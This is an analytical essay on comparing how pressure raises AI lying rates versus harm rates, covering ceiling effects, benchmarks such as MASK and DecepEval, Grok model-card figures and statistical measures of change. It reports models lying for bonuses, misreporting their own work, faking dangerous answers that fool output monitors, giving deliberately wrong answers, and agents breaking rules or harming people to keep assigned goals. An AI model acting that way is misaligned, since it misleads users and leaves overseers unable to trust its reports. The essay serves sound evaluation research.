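# Ceiling effects from refusal training when comparing AI lying rates with harm rates

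## What it means to say that pressure erodes honesty faster than harm avoidance

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and current models refuse almost all of the openly harmful ones. The same models lie fairly often in tests where a sales target, a bonus or an instruction makes a lie useful. This difference does not by itself show that honesty is the weaker trait or that pressure erodes it faster, because of a measurement problem called the ceiling effect. When nearly every run of a test earns the best possible score, real differences in the underlying tendency are hard to see.

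Suppose a tester runs one model on two sets of tasks, first under ordinary conditions and then under pressure, and gets four numbers.

| | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model does harm | 1% | 4% |
| Runs in which the model lies | 30% | 50% |

Which behaviour eroded faster? The answer depends on the measure of change.

### Lying, harm, refusal and pressure

A lie is an assertion of something the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. Applying this definition to a language model requires a way to find out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and treats a consistent answer as its belief. It then puts the same fact into a prompt that rewards a false statement,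 and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. A model that gets the poverty rate wrong out of ignorance has not lied, and neither has one that evades the question. The procedure is weakest on intent, which is written into the scenarios and not checked separately.

Other studies count deception, which is a broader category than lying. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents assigned work among colleagues in a simulated company chat. Two of the agents knew from private messages that their user refused to work with a certain colleague, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Among agents running on open-weight models, 135 pursued this preference, and 107 of those either made a false claim or offered a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The second tactic misleads without a false sentence, so a deception count that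 includes it will be at least as high as a count of lies on the same runs.

Harm also covers two behaviours. In harmful compliance, someone asks for something dangerous and the model supplies it. In harmful action, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps) does damage while pursuing its goal, often without being asked to. A model can refuse harmful requests and still take harmful actions unasked. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic tasks. In one setting with a limit on position size, two models broke the rules in 92% and 94% of runs without being asked, while under one form of explicit request the violation rate was 0% for all eight. One reading is that the explicit request triggers a refusal, which doesn't happen when an agent finds the violation on its own.

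Refusal training teaches a model to decline malicious requests, and its results are usually reported as refusal rates. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and helps with the rest, its harm rate is 1%. A fall in refusals from 99% to 96% sounds smaller than a rise in harm from 1% to 4%, though both describe the same change. Using failure rates throughout avoids switching between the two. The lying rate is the share of runs in which the model lies, and the harm rate is the share in which it gives harmful help or takes a harmful action. A refusal rate can be converted to a harm rate this way only if every run ends in either refusal or harm, but an agent can also get lost in its task and do neither.

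Pressure is anything in the situation that makes lying or harming locally advantageous, such as a target, a threat or an order. The neutral rate is the failure rate on the same tasks with the pressure removed, and erosion is the change from the neutral rate to the rate under pressure. In one scenario from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the model plays Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait was thirty-eight minutes, the hospital earns a bonus for anything below thirty, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judges that the honest figure is the right one to enter, yet it enters twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. A neutral version of the scenario keeps the same options but replaces the sentences about the bonus and the job with mundane ones, and the model no longer enters the false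 figure in most runs. Without the neutral version, a reader could not tell how many of the 20 false entries were due to the bonus.

### A level, a change and a disposition

"Pressure erodes honesty faster" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The simplest form of the claim is that models under pressure lie more often than they do harm. This compares the levels of the two behaviours, and it is true in the invented example, where the rates are 50% and 4%. The MASK benchmark also reports levels. Its 2025 scores ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, though newer models have since replaced those it tested. Its neutral questions establish what the model believes, so they don't provide a separate neutral lying rate to subtract. Levels can mislead even within one behaviour. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents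 that use tools, most models had more deceptive runs under orders from an authority than under any other type of pressure. But *AgentDecept* warns that its categories of pressure differ in size, so the counts don't establish the risk per task or any causal effect of the type of pressure.

Measuring how much pressure erodes honesty also requires the rate of deception without pressure. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to deceive. In its long multi-step tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.3% of neutral runs and 83.3% of induced ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1.5% to 47.8%. Claude Opus 5 deceived more often under inducement, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose by more percentage points (46.3, compared with 25). These results support the paper's conclusion that baseline honesty and resistance to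 inducement are different things. The benchmark has no matching set of harm tasks, so it cannot show whether pressure erodes honesty faster than harm avoidance.

The third claim is that the model's disposition to be honest is weaker than its disposition to avoid harm. Nobody observes a disposition. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat such tendencies as hidden quantities that an analyst has to estimate from behaviour, and they start from a model that psychologists use for exam questions:

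P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the strength of the trait in the test-taker, b is how much of it the item demands, and a sets how steeply the probability of success rises as θ passes b. (For many tendencies too much is as bad as too little, so the full model adds an upper limit, but the one-sided form is enough here.) Take a = 1 and count a run without failure as a success. If θ is 4.6 units above b, the model fails 1% of the time. If θ is 0.85 above b, it fails 30% of the time. These are the two neutral rates in the invented example, and a single value of θ could produce both if the lying tasks were more tempting. Honesty and harm avoidance would also each have their own θ, on scales with no common unit, which makes the comparison harder still. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly object that, in current practice, an overall rate shifts with the mix of situations in the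 test and can make the effect of a refusal mechanism look like a tendency.

A measured harm rate can differ greatly from a model's underlying tendency to cause harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, placed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in a simulated mailbox where it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. When the model had to find the relevant facts itself, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of 1,880 runs. This low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because 84% of the runs reached neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Of the runs that did reach a decision, about one in six was harmful. When the model was shown the facts and the harmful option was spelled out, the harm rate on the same conflicts was 45.3%. These results come from one older model, and an author who checked 30 of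 the mailbox runs by hand agreed with the automatic grader on only 25, so the exact split is uncertain, though the gap between 2.8% and 45.3% is too large for that to matter much.

Refusals can lower a lying rate too. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous inducements on Claude Opus 5 from one to four, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the heavier pressure made the manipulation easier to recognise. They tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order. Still, it seems unlikely that the added pressure made the model more honest, which suggests that a lying rate is not a direct measure of honesty.

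### Who claims that honesty gives way first

It is hard to find a published paper that states outright that honesty gives way before harm avoidance. The closest is *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025), which tested more than 80 models on openly harmful questions. Each model had to sacrifice one value by refusing, answering, or pretending to answer with instructions that sounded dangerous but did not work. Many models pretended to answer rather than refuse, though some, including GPT-5, almost never did.

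Panfilov and colleagues measure how often models pick each option in a forced choice. Without a neutral condition, this shows which value a model ranks lower when honesty and harm avoidance conflict, but not the rate at which pressure erodes either one. Unlike a false sales claim, the lie in this test also protects against harm, since its target is someone asking for something dangerous. Panfilov and colleagues found no relationship between their results and MASK lying rates for the models included in both tests, which is a reason to doubt that "honesty" refers to a single trait across such tests.

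Reblitz-Richardson came closer to testing the claim itself. The scenarios include one family that tempts the model to fabricate success and another that tempts it to harm an absent third party, and both families include matched versions with the pressure removed. Reblitz-Richardson measured how often the model took an action it had itself judged wrong. One of the possible outcomes written down before data collection was that this gap would be smallest for harm, as expected if the choice of action responds to harm in the way refusal does. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the gap was 22% in both families, counting only scenarios in which the pressure had some effect. A finer measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option and corrected using the matched versions, put the part due to pressure at 0.08 for honesty (95% interval 0.02 to 0.13) and −0.01 for harm (−0.09 to 0.07). The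 point estimates lean towards honesty eroding first, but the harm figure rests on 21 scenarios, and Reblitz-Richardson treats it as neither supporting nor excluding the prediction. That seems right, and a 7-billion-parameter model would be weak evidence for a general claim in any case.

There is also plenty of evidence that harm avoidance gives way under pressure. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) gave eight models increasingly forceful sales instructions while a simulated customer's health, money or safety was at stake. With no sales pressure, the average score was 1.08 on a scale from 1 (protected the user) to 10 (complied fully with the harmful directive). Under commercial pressure, six of the eight models scored 7 or higher in 17% to 41% of scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. The study cannot show whether honesty or harm avoidance erodes faster, because it combines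 them in one score. For example, Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, a lie that was itself the harmful act.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) separates honesty from harm avoidance somewhat more. Its agents pick memes in a simulated market, and GPT-5.1 chose the most harmful category 21.74 percentage points more often when its survival was threatened. The share of those choices that followed an explicit acknowledgement of harm fell from 100% to 42.86%. This second figure does not measure lying, because silence about harm is not a false assertion. But the first shows harm avoidance eroding by about as much as honesty does in the invented example.

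The idea that pressure erodes honesty first is better treated as a question that arises when people compare honesty tests with harm tests. Most of those tests used different tasks and pressures, and had very different rates before any pressure was applied.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a company that deploys AI agents can fund one project this quarter and must choose between honesty and harm avoidance. If the project is monitoring, reviewers need to know how many lies and how many harmful actions to expect under working conditions, and how much damage each does. One harmful action may well outweigh a great many lies. A manager deciding whether to remove the sales targets from the agents' instructions needs to know instead how much pressure raises the failure rate, because removing the targets will eliminate only that increase.

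Training is meant to change a model's disposition, or how it tends to behave in situations nobody has tested. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice, among other sources, as treating such tendencies as key to predicting what AI systems do. A trainer who sees a 1% harm rate, concludes that harm avoidance is finished, and moves the whole budget to honesty is assuming that the tests covered more than open requests. The extra spending might not improve honesty much either. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time, and the only training method with a statistically clear effect reduced that to 40%.

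The two behaviours also interfere with each other, so it is risky to fix one before the other. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that honesty work is most critical where humans cannot verify the answers, such as when checking a model for hidden goals. An overseer who relies on a model's own reports to catch harmful actions will miss the ones it lies about. Dishonesty can also inflate the harm figures. The fake dangerous answers that Panfilov and colleagues collected fooled every output-based monitor they tried, so models were scored as having helped an attacker when they had given no real help. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user means to misuse them. Training the model to stop doing this might lead it to refuse honestly, or to give the correct answer to someone who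 intends to misuse it.

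## Why harm tests start near the ceiling and many lying tests do not

Models refuse openly harmful chat requests because developers train them on such requests. Lying tests usually set a legitimate task in which a false statement would help, and that kind of lying is harder to train against. The gap between the two starting rates also depends on the tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a harm rate of 0% in chat and a lying rate of 43%. Less than a year later, after the model and both tests had changed, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.10% for harm and 0.67% for lying.

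### How refusal training works

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) outlines the procedure. It starts from a policy, under which the model should refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law but should still answer questions that are merely sensitive or controversial. xAI then fine-tunes the model on worked examples that reason about this policy. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until it is likely to produce similar text itself, so the model acquires a habit of checking requests against the policy as well as a habit of refusing.

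The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. xAI uses both harmful and benign requests. If all the requests were harmful, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything, so the benign ones teach it when not to refuse. xAI also has the model apply adversarial attacks, which exposes it to disguised requests (jailbreaks) as well as plain ones.

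To test the result, xAI gave Grok 4.20 several thousand single-message requests in six languages that violated its safety policy, and had a second model grade the answers. Grok 4.20 helped with 0% of them, to the nearest percent. With a jailbreak added to the user's message, the rate was 1%.

Models are easy to train to refuse overt requests because the evidence of harm is in the request itself. A refusal is always a safe answer, and it looks much the same whether the request concerns fraud or explosives. A grader can usually tell from a single exchange whether the model refused. Reacting to a trigger in an overt request is often enough, so the model may not even need to think about the harm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a request or have simply learned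 to react to a trigger.

Lies told inside a legitimate task are much harder to train away. Suppose a company asks a model for a press statement about a product that has just failed a safety test. This is an ordinary request, and a model that refused to write press statements would be of little use, so it has to write the statement without saying anything false. A grader then has to decide whether each sentence is false and whether the model knew it was, and the transcript may not show either. The pressure to lie also often comes from the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, and developers train models to follow those instructions.

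xAI does train against lying, by a separate route. While training Grok 4.20, it had a language model judge the severity of undesirable behaviour, including deception, and reduced the reward accordingly. It applied this penalty both in environments designed to provoke a particular behaviour and more generally across several others. Such a penalty can only reduce the lies that the judge notices.

Earlier Grok models relied on other methods. For Grok 4, xAI put an instruction to be honest in the system prompt, so the 43% lying rate already includes the benefit of that instruction. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing lies, yet Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4, in 49% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. The claimed reduction is presumably relative to a version of Grok 4.1 without the training, for which xAI gives no figure.

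### What the MASK lying rate measures

These lying rates come from MASK, which checks a model's statement under pressure against its belief. The tester sends the pressure prompt once. To establish the belief, the tester asks the model directly about the same proposition three times in separate conversations, telling it beforehand only that it is a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester also asks two related questions.

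A judge model then converts the pressured answer and the belief into values for the proposition, and a program compares the two. Ren and colleagues chose this method because the judge was unreliable when asked directly whether a statement and a belief agreed. One type of item skips the belief questions because its system prompt tells the model the relevant fact and then encourages it to tell the user something else.

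MASK reports how often models lie under pressure, which isn't enough to calculate how much the pressure erodes their honesty. It defines a model's beliefs by its answers to neutral questions, so the lying rate on those questions is zero by definition. Using that zero as the baseline would attribute every lie to the pressure, and DecepEval's neutral runs show that this could be badly wrong.

The lying rate is also high partly by design. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, the writers of the pressure prompts worked adversarially against seven models of the time. Ren and colleagues then removed or rewrote items that failed any of several criteria, one of which was that a model had given a deceptive answer. This is a sensible way to separate more honest models from less honest ones, but it makes the average lying rate a poor guide to how often models lie in ordinary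 use. The requests in a chat harm test, by contrast, are close to the ones developers have trained their models to refuse.

In March 2025 Ren and colleagues reported lying rates for 30 models. Apart from two very small models, the rates ranged from 21.5% to 63.0%. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rate, 13.1%, but it answered honestly in only 13.9% of cases. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

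Cases where a model has no belief, like evasions, do not count as lies, and this affects comparisons between large models too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied at similar rates, 26.6% and 28.0% of all cases, but Claude answered honestly in 47.6% of cases and Llama in only 21.6%. Among clear answers, Claude lied in 36% and Llama in 56%. A reader on the forum LessWrong proposed a measure of this kind. Ren and colleagues replied that a model that always evades should score 0% for lying, though they acknowledged that their evasion category also contains lies of omission.

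Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose to 42.1% when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an item as a lie if the model lied at least once. On the same items, the model's rate can therefore be 27%, 36% or 42%, depending on the counting rule.

The MASK results also suggest that openly asking a model for a falsehood isn't enough to make it refuse. Scale Labs reports that about half of the disinformation prompts ask directly for a false position, compared with 15% to 25% in other categories. Yet Ren and colleagues found that no category accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. Refusal training seems to have taught these models to recognise requests for weapons or fraud much better than requests for falsehoods.

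### Harm and lying rates for five Grok models

The table below covers five Grok models, ending with the one in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026, corrected 17 August). xAI reported the older results as fractions to two decimal places, so those percentages are whole numbers.

| Model and date of first card or latest update | Harmful help in chat | Harmful help in agent tasks (AgentHarm) | Lying | Honesty test |
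|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 14% | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | 7% | 14% | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning (November 2025) | 5% | 4% | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 30% | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 1.10% | not reported | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | not reported | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

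In the first four rows, the two behaviours start from very different rates, at least if harm means harmful help in chat. But in the last two rows, both models had rates below 2% on both tests, and Grok 4.5 gave harmful help slightly more often than it lied.

The table can't show that honesty has improved over time, because its test versions are not comparable. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK but did not describe the modification. It reported 27% for Grok 4.20 and 43% for Grok 4, and the Grok 4 figure matches the one in that model's own card. If xAI reused the old result, its conclusion that Grok 4.20 is significantly more honest rests partly on a comparison between two different tests. xAI also suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement.

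The figures in the harm column are also not directly comparable across Grok versions. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its earlier cards covered only the English prompts, so Grok 4's 0% applies only to English. Some of the apparent deterioration from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 may come from adding the other five languages. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI used requests whose intent ranged from obvious to well hidden. A rate of about 1% on that mixture could reflect stronger or weaker refusal behaviour than 0% on requests with obvious intent, and the published averages are not enough to determine which.

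### Harm rates outside direct chat requests

AgentHarm tests whether a model will use tools to carry out malicious multi-step tasks, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. xAI ran it without jailbreaks. Grok 4.20 helped with 0% of the harmful requests in chat and 30% of those in AgentHarm. The AgentHarm tasks are explicitly malicious, so hidden intent cannot explain the difference. The model may have learned to refuse mostly from chat examples, and so refuse less reliably when it is calling tools. xAI doesn't test this explanation, and the two sets of tasks also differ in content.

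The difference between chat and agent tasks also varies. Grok 4.1 without reasoning helped with 5% of the chat requests and 4% of the AgentHarm tasks. With reasoning, its AgentHarm rate was 14%. A harm rate near zero therefore applies to a particular model on a particular kind of request and shouldn't be used as a measure of harm avoidance in general.

Even in chat, a different test can produce a much higher rate. xAI also ran an automated audit of Grok 4.20, using a tool that builds detailed scenarios from handwritten starting points and presses the model towards a particular behaviour. For cooperation with misuse, the violation rate was 14% in chat and 18% in agent settings, and it was 32% when the auditors overrode the system prompt. xAI links this vulnerability to better compliance with system prompts, and suggests that much the same change may have made the model more honest.

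The system prompt seems to matter a good deal in the audit, which used tasks on which Grok 4.20 was already failing fairly often. On xAI's standard refusal test, adding a jailbreak to the system prompt left the model's harm rate at 0%, which on its own would suggest that the deployer's instructions have no effect on harm avoidance. The ceiling effect need not be the whole explanation for this difference, because the two tests differ in more than their starting rates.

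Jailbreak results are also a poor substitute for measuring harm under pressure, which requires testing the same requests with and without the pressure. Grok 4.1 with reasoning answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% of those with a jailbreak. For Grok 4.6, the rates were 0.93% on general harmful requests and 0.04% on the standard jailbreak set. Jailbreaks may have lowered these rates because their templates are easy to recognise, but the difference may also come from which requests were tested. xAI describes the Grok 4.1 test as checking whether a jailbreak gets the model to answer requests that it would previously have refused, so the jailbreak figure may leave out the requests it was already willing to answer. xAI describes the Grok 4.6 jailbreaks as a separate set of attacks.

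### When role-play no longer counts as lying

The published lying rate fell from 27% in the Grok 4.20 card to 0.67% in the Grok 4.5 card. The newer card uses MASK-Rectified, a test whose dataset is derived from MASK but which does not count a response as a lie if the model is "obviously (model-aware) role-playing, rather than asserting a genuine belief". xAI gives no result for Grok 4.5 under the old rule or for Grok 4.20 under the new one, so the fall could come mostly from the model or mostly from the rule. Grading one set of answers under both rules would show how much the rule contributed.

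Exempting role-play changes only the lying rate. A false statement in a story is not a lie if everyone involved understands that it is a story. Working instructions for a weapon are still dangerous when a fictional chemist recites them, so there is no reason to exempt role-play from a harm test. The exemption can therefore shrink the gap between the two starting rates even if the model's behavior stays the same.

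Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence for the rule. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a breach that the agent has reason to hide, the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and its reply included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise, and the stage directions make that hard to dispute.

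Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether MASK prompts looked like ones they would see in deployment. All except Gemma rated most categories of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. A lie requires intent to deceive, and a model lacks that intent if it thinks nobody will believe its statement. They caution, however, that asking about realism is itself a strong hint, and that a model may not consider the matter until someone asks.

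Ren and colleagues tried to exclude this problem. They left out clear role-play and obviously fictional settings, and they avoided placeholder names that would make a prompt look like a test. After GPT-4o answered, they also asked it whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to release it from the role. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is good evidence that the model knew which of its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, because a model that was only playing a role would also admit that its statements were untrue.

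The main argument against the rule is that assigned roles are normal in deployment. A company uses the system prompt to give its sales agent a name, an employer and a target, and the customer who reads a false answer has not agreed to role-play. Grok 4.1 was also in an assigned role when it gave the false assurance about the supplement in Petrova and Burden's sales tests. A rule that excused such answers would exclude the behaviour the test is meant to find.

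The rule also requires a grader to decide what the model was aware of, which is at least as hard as deciding what it believed. And even if a model recognises the tests as fiction, a low lying rate on them doesn't show what it would do in a situation it believed was real.

The exception seems right for an answer like Gemini's, which is visibly written as fiction, but wrong for a plain false answer given in an assigned role. How MASK-Rectified treats such a plain false answer depends on how its grader interprets "obviously", and xAI gives no examples. Until someone publishes results under both rules, a lying rate of 0.67% is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 rarely lies.

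### Models from OpenAI and Anthropic

Independent results for other developers' models show that high lying rates were not universal, even under MASK's original grading. Scale Labs tests models on 500 private items, and its leaderboard reports the share of cases in which they do not lie. OpenAI's o3-mini lied in 50% to 53% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning lied in about 28%, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning in about 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning in just under 5%. These low rates are partly due to the rule that evasions and missing beliefs are not lies, but not to any exemption for role-play. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models.

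More recent models also do well on the public items. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a social game, reran MASK on 12 models that handle both images and text, and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores. The study's hypothesis was that more honest models would be worse at playing the impostor, who has to deceive the other players, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini won about as often as the average model. A high MASK score is therefore compatible with the ability to deceive competently when a game requires it, though this doesn't imply that either model tends to lie elsewhere.

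xAI has compared its models with competitors' on HackerBench, its internal test of cybersecurity requests. The test includes harmful, borderline and dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and malicious applications) that xAI thinks a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8%, GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Each model ran with its own developer's standard safeguards. These rates are far from the ceiling, but the test is xAI's, and OpenAI and Anthropic may allow some of these requests on purpose, so the rates may partly measure disagreement about what a model should refuse.

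xAI's FalseClaimBench offers a check on honesty without an assigned persona or a fictional setting. It compares an agent's report of its work with the files it actually left behind, to find out whether the agent claims edits, fixes or commands that it never carried out. Grok 4.5's claims were fully true in 84% of cases, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. FalseClaimBench has no belief check, so an unknown share of the false claims were honest mistakes, and the remaining 16% for Grok 4.5 is not a lying rate in MASK's sense. Still, it would take only about one deliberate falsehood among every 24 of those false claims to match the model's 0.67% on MASK-Rectified.

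## Four measures of the same change and the question each answers

In the invented example, pressure raises a model's harm rate from 1% to 4% and its lying rate from 30% to 50%. Lying increases more on two of the four common measures of change, and harm increases more on the other two. In the formulas for these measures, p₀ is the neutral failure rate and p₁ is the failure rate under pressure.

| Measure | Formula | Harm, 1% to 4% | Lying, 30% to 50% | Which eroded more |
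|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point change | p₁ − p₀ | 3 points | 20 points | Honesty |
| Failure ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 4.0 | 1.67 | Harm avoidance |
| Retention ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0.970 (3.0% of safe behaviour lost) | 0.714 (28.6% lost) | Honesty |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 4.1 | 2.3 | Harm avoidance |

The odds of failure are the number of failed runs divided by the number of runs without failure. The neutral lying runs have 30 lies for every 70 honest runs, so the odds are 0.43. Under pressure there are 50 lies for every 50 honest runs, so the odds are 1 and the odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.43, or 2.3. The retention ratio shrinks as erosion grows, so it is easier to read as a loss. A ratio of 0.714 means that the model had 28.6% fewer honest runs under pressure.

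All four results are correct, but they leave very different impressions. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on the scale used to report its effect. It adds that newspapers mostly choose relative effects, which sound more sensational. A newspaper would probably report that this model's harm rate had quadrupled.

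### Counting failures or counting successes

The claim that pressure caused a larger "relative drop" in honesty than in harm avoidance is ambiguous because "relative" doesn't specify what to divide by. The share of runs without a lie fell by 28.6% and the share without harm fell by 3.0%, which supports the claim. But in the same runs, the share with a lie rose by 67% and the share with harm rose by 300%, which supports the opposite conclusion.

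Suppose for simplicity that pressure never prevents a failure. Then in 100 runs of the lying tasks, the model lies either way in 30, lies only under pressure in 20, and stays honest in 50. Dividing the 20 by all 100 runs gives the change of 20 percentage points. Dividing it by the 30 lies that would have happened anyway gives the 67% rise, and dividing it by the 70 runs that would otherwise have been honest gives the 28.6% loss. For harm, the corresponding groups contain 1, 3 and 96 runs, so the 3 extra harmful runs are a 300% rise over the 1 that would have happened anyway, but a loss of about 3% of the 99 that would otherwise have been harmless.

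Medical statisticians have argued about this since at least 1958, when the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether to count the living or the dead. She pointed out that a treatment's percentage increase in survivors can differ greatly from its percentage decrease in deaths (Huitfeldt, 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). Colnet and colleagues give the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at both moderate and mild risk. The share of patients who avoided a stroke rose by 10% in the moderate-risk group but by only 1% in the mild-risk group. The treatment therefore worked equally well in both groups if one counts strokes, but about ten times better in the moderate-risk group if one counts people without strokes.

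*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) shows that such reversals follow a pattern. As an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to grow, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. Suppose 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail an exam, and lowering the pass mark cuts these rates to 5% and 13%. The ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, and the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, though nothing about the candidates has changed. Refusal training makes harm rare in much the same way, so a harm test should show a large failure ratio and a small retention loss even if pressure has no special effect on harm avoidance.

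This has led researchers to opposite conclusions about real policies. When some US schools began to require hepatitis B vaccination for entry, the vaccination rate among ninth-graders rose from 46% to 89% for white pupils and from 32% to 84% for black pupils. Morita and colleagues (2008) compared the vaccination rates, whose white-to-black ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.06, and found that the requirement had greatly reduced the disparity. But the black-to-white ratio of the rates of going unvaccinated rose from 1.26 to 1.45. Scanlan notes that the disparity had thus increased under the approach of the US National Center for Health Statistics. The Center's report, *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* by Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues (2005), treats the choice between favourable and adverse events as separate from the choice between absolute and relative terms. It recommended relative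 differences in adverse outcomes for consistency.

Scanlan objects that such a convention is arbitrary, because the forces that keep some pupils from getting vaccinated are the same whichever group one counts. The objection also applies to AI tests. Requiring analysts to always compare failure rates would stop them from contradicting each other, but in the invented example it would also decide the question in advance.

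The four measures are related, so their even split doesn't show that the evidence is balanced. Scanlan points out that whenever one of the two relative comparisons disagrees with the percentage-point change, the other must agree with it. If lying rises by more points than harm but by a smaller ratio, lying must have the higher neutral rate. It therefore starts with fewer honest runs than harm has harmless ones, and losing more of them means losing a larger share. The odds ratio also depends on the other measures, because it equals the failure ratio divided by the retention ratio.

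An analyst can therefore check whether a verdict depends on the measure by calculating only the failure ratio and the retention ratio. If both show more erosion for lying, the percentage-point change and the odds ratio will too. For example, if the harm rate had risen from 1% to only 1.5%, its failure ratio would have been 1.5 and its loss of safe behaviour 0.5%. All four measures would then have shown more erosion for lying.

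### Percentage points, extra incidents and severity

The percentage-point change shows how many more failures to expect. In a million runs of each kind, pressure adds 30,000 harms and 200,000 lies. Its reciprocal is the number of runs per additional failure, about 33 for harm and 5 for lying. Doctors use the same calculation to find how many patients they must treat to prevent one bad outcome.

Epidemiologists have a strong argument for comparing absolute differences when resources are limited. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but the doses would cure three more people in that group and five more in the second. Choosing the group with the larger ratio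 would therefore cure fewer people.

VanderWeele and Knol find the same conflict in data on lung cancer. Asbestos raised the risk about sixfold for non-smokers, from 0.11% to 0.67%, and less than fivefold for smokers, from 0.95% to 4.50%. Yet removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Thompson and Zhao (2020) write in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* that by 2007 the STROBE statement, a guide to reporting observational studies, described a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public-health and clinical decisions.

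The percentage-point change also averages as most people expect. In the blood-pressure example, the treatment cut the risk by 8 points for the 47% of patients at moderate risk and by 0.6 points for the other 53%. The average of these reductions, weighted by group size, is about 4.5 points, which is the reduction for all patients together. Likewise, the change on a benchmark is the average of the changes on its parts, weighted by their share of the runs.

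The medical argument doesn't transfer directly to lying and harm. VanderWeele and Knol can recommend the group with more cures, "all other things being equal", because a cure is the same outcome in both groups. A lie and a harmful action are different outcomes, so a developer who wants to compare 200,000 extra lies with 30,000 extra harmful actions has to decide how bad each is. Pressure does more damage through harmful actions than through lies if the average extra harmful action does more than about 6.7 times (200,000 divided by 30,000) as much damage as the average extra lie.

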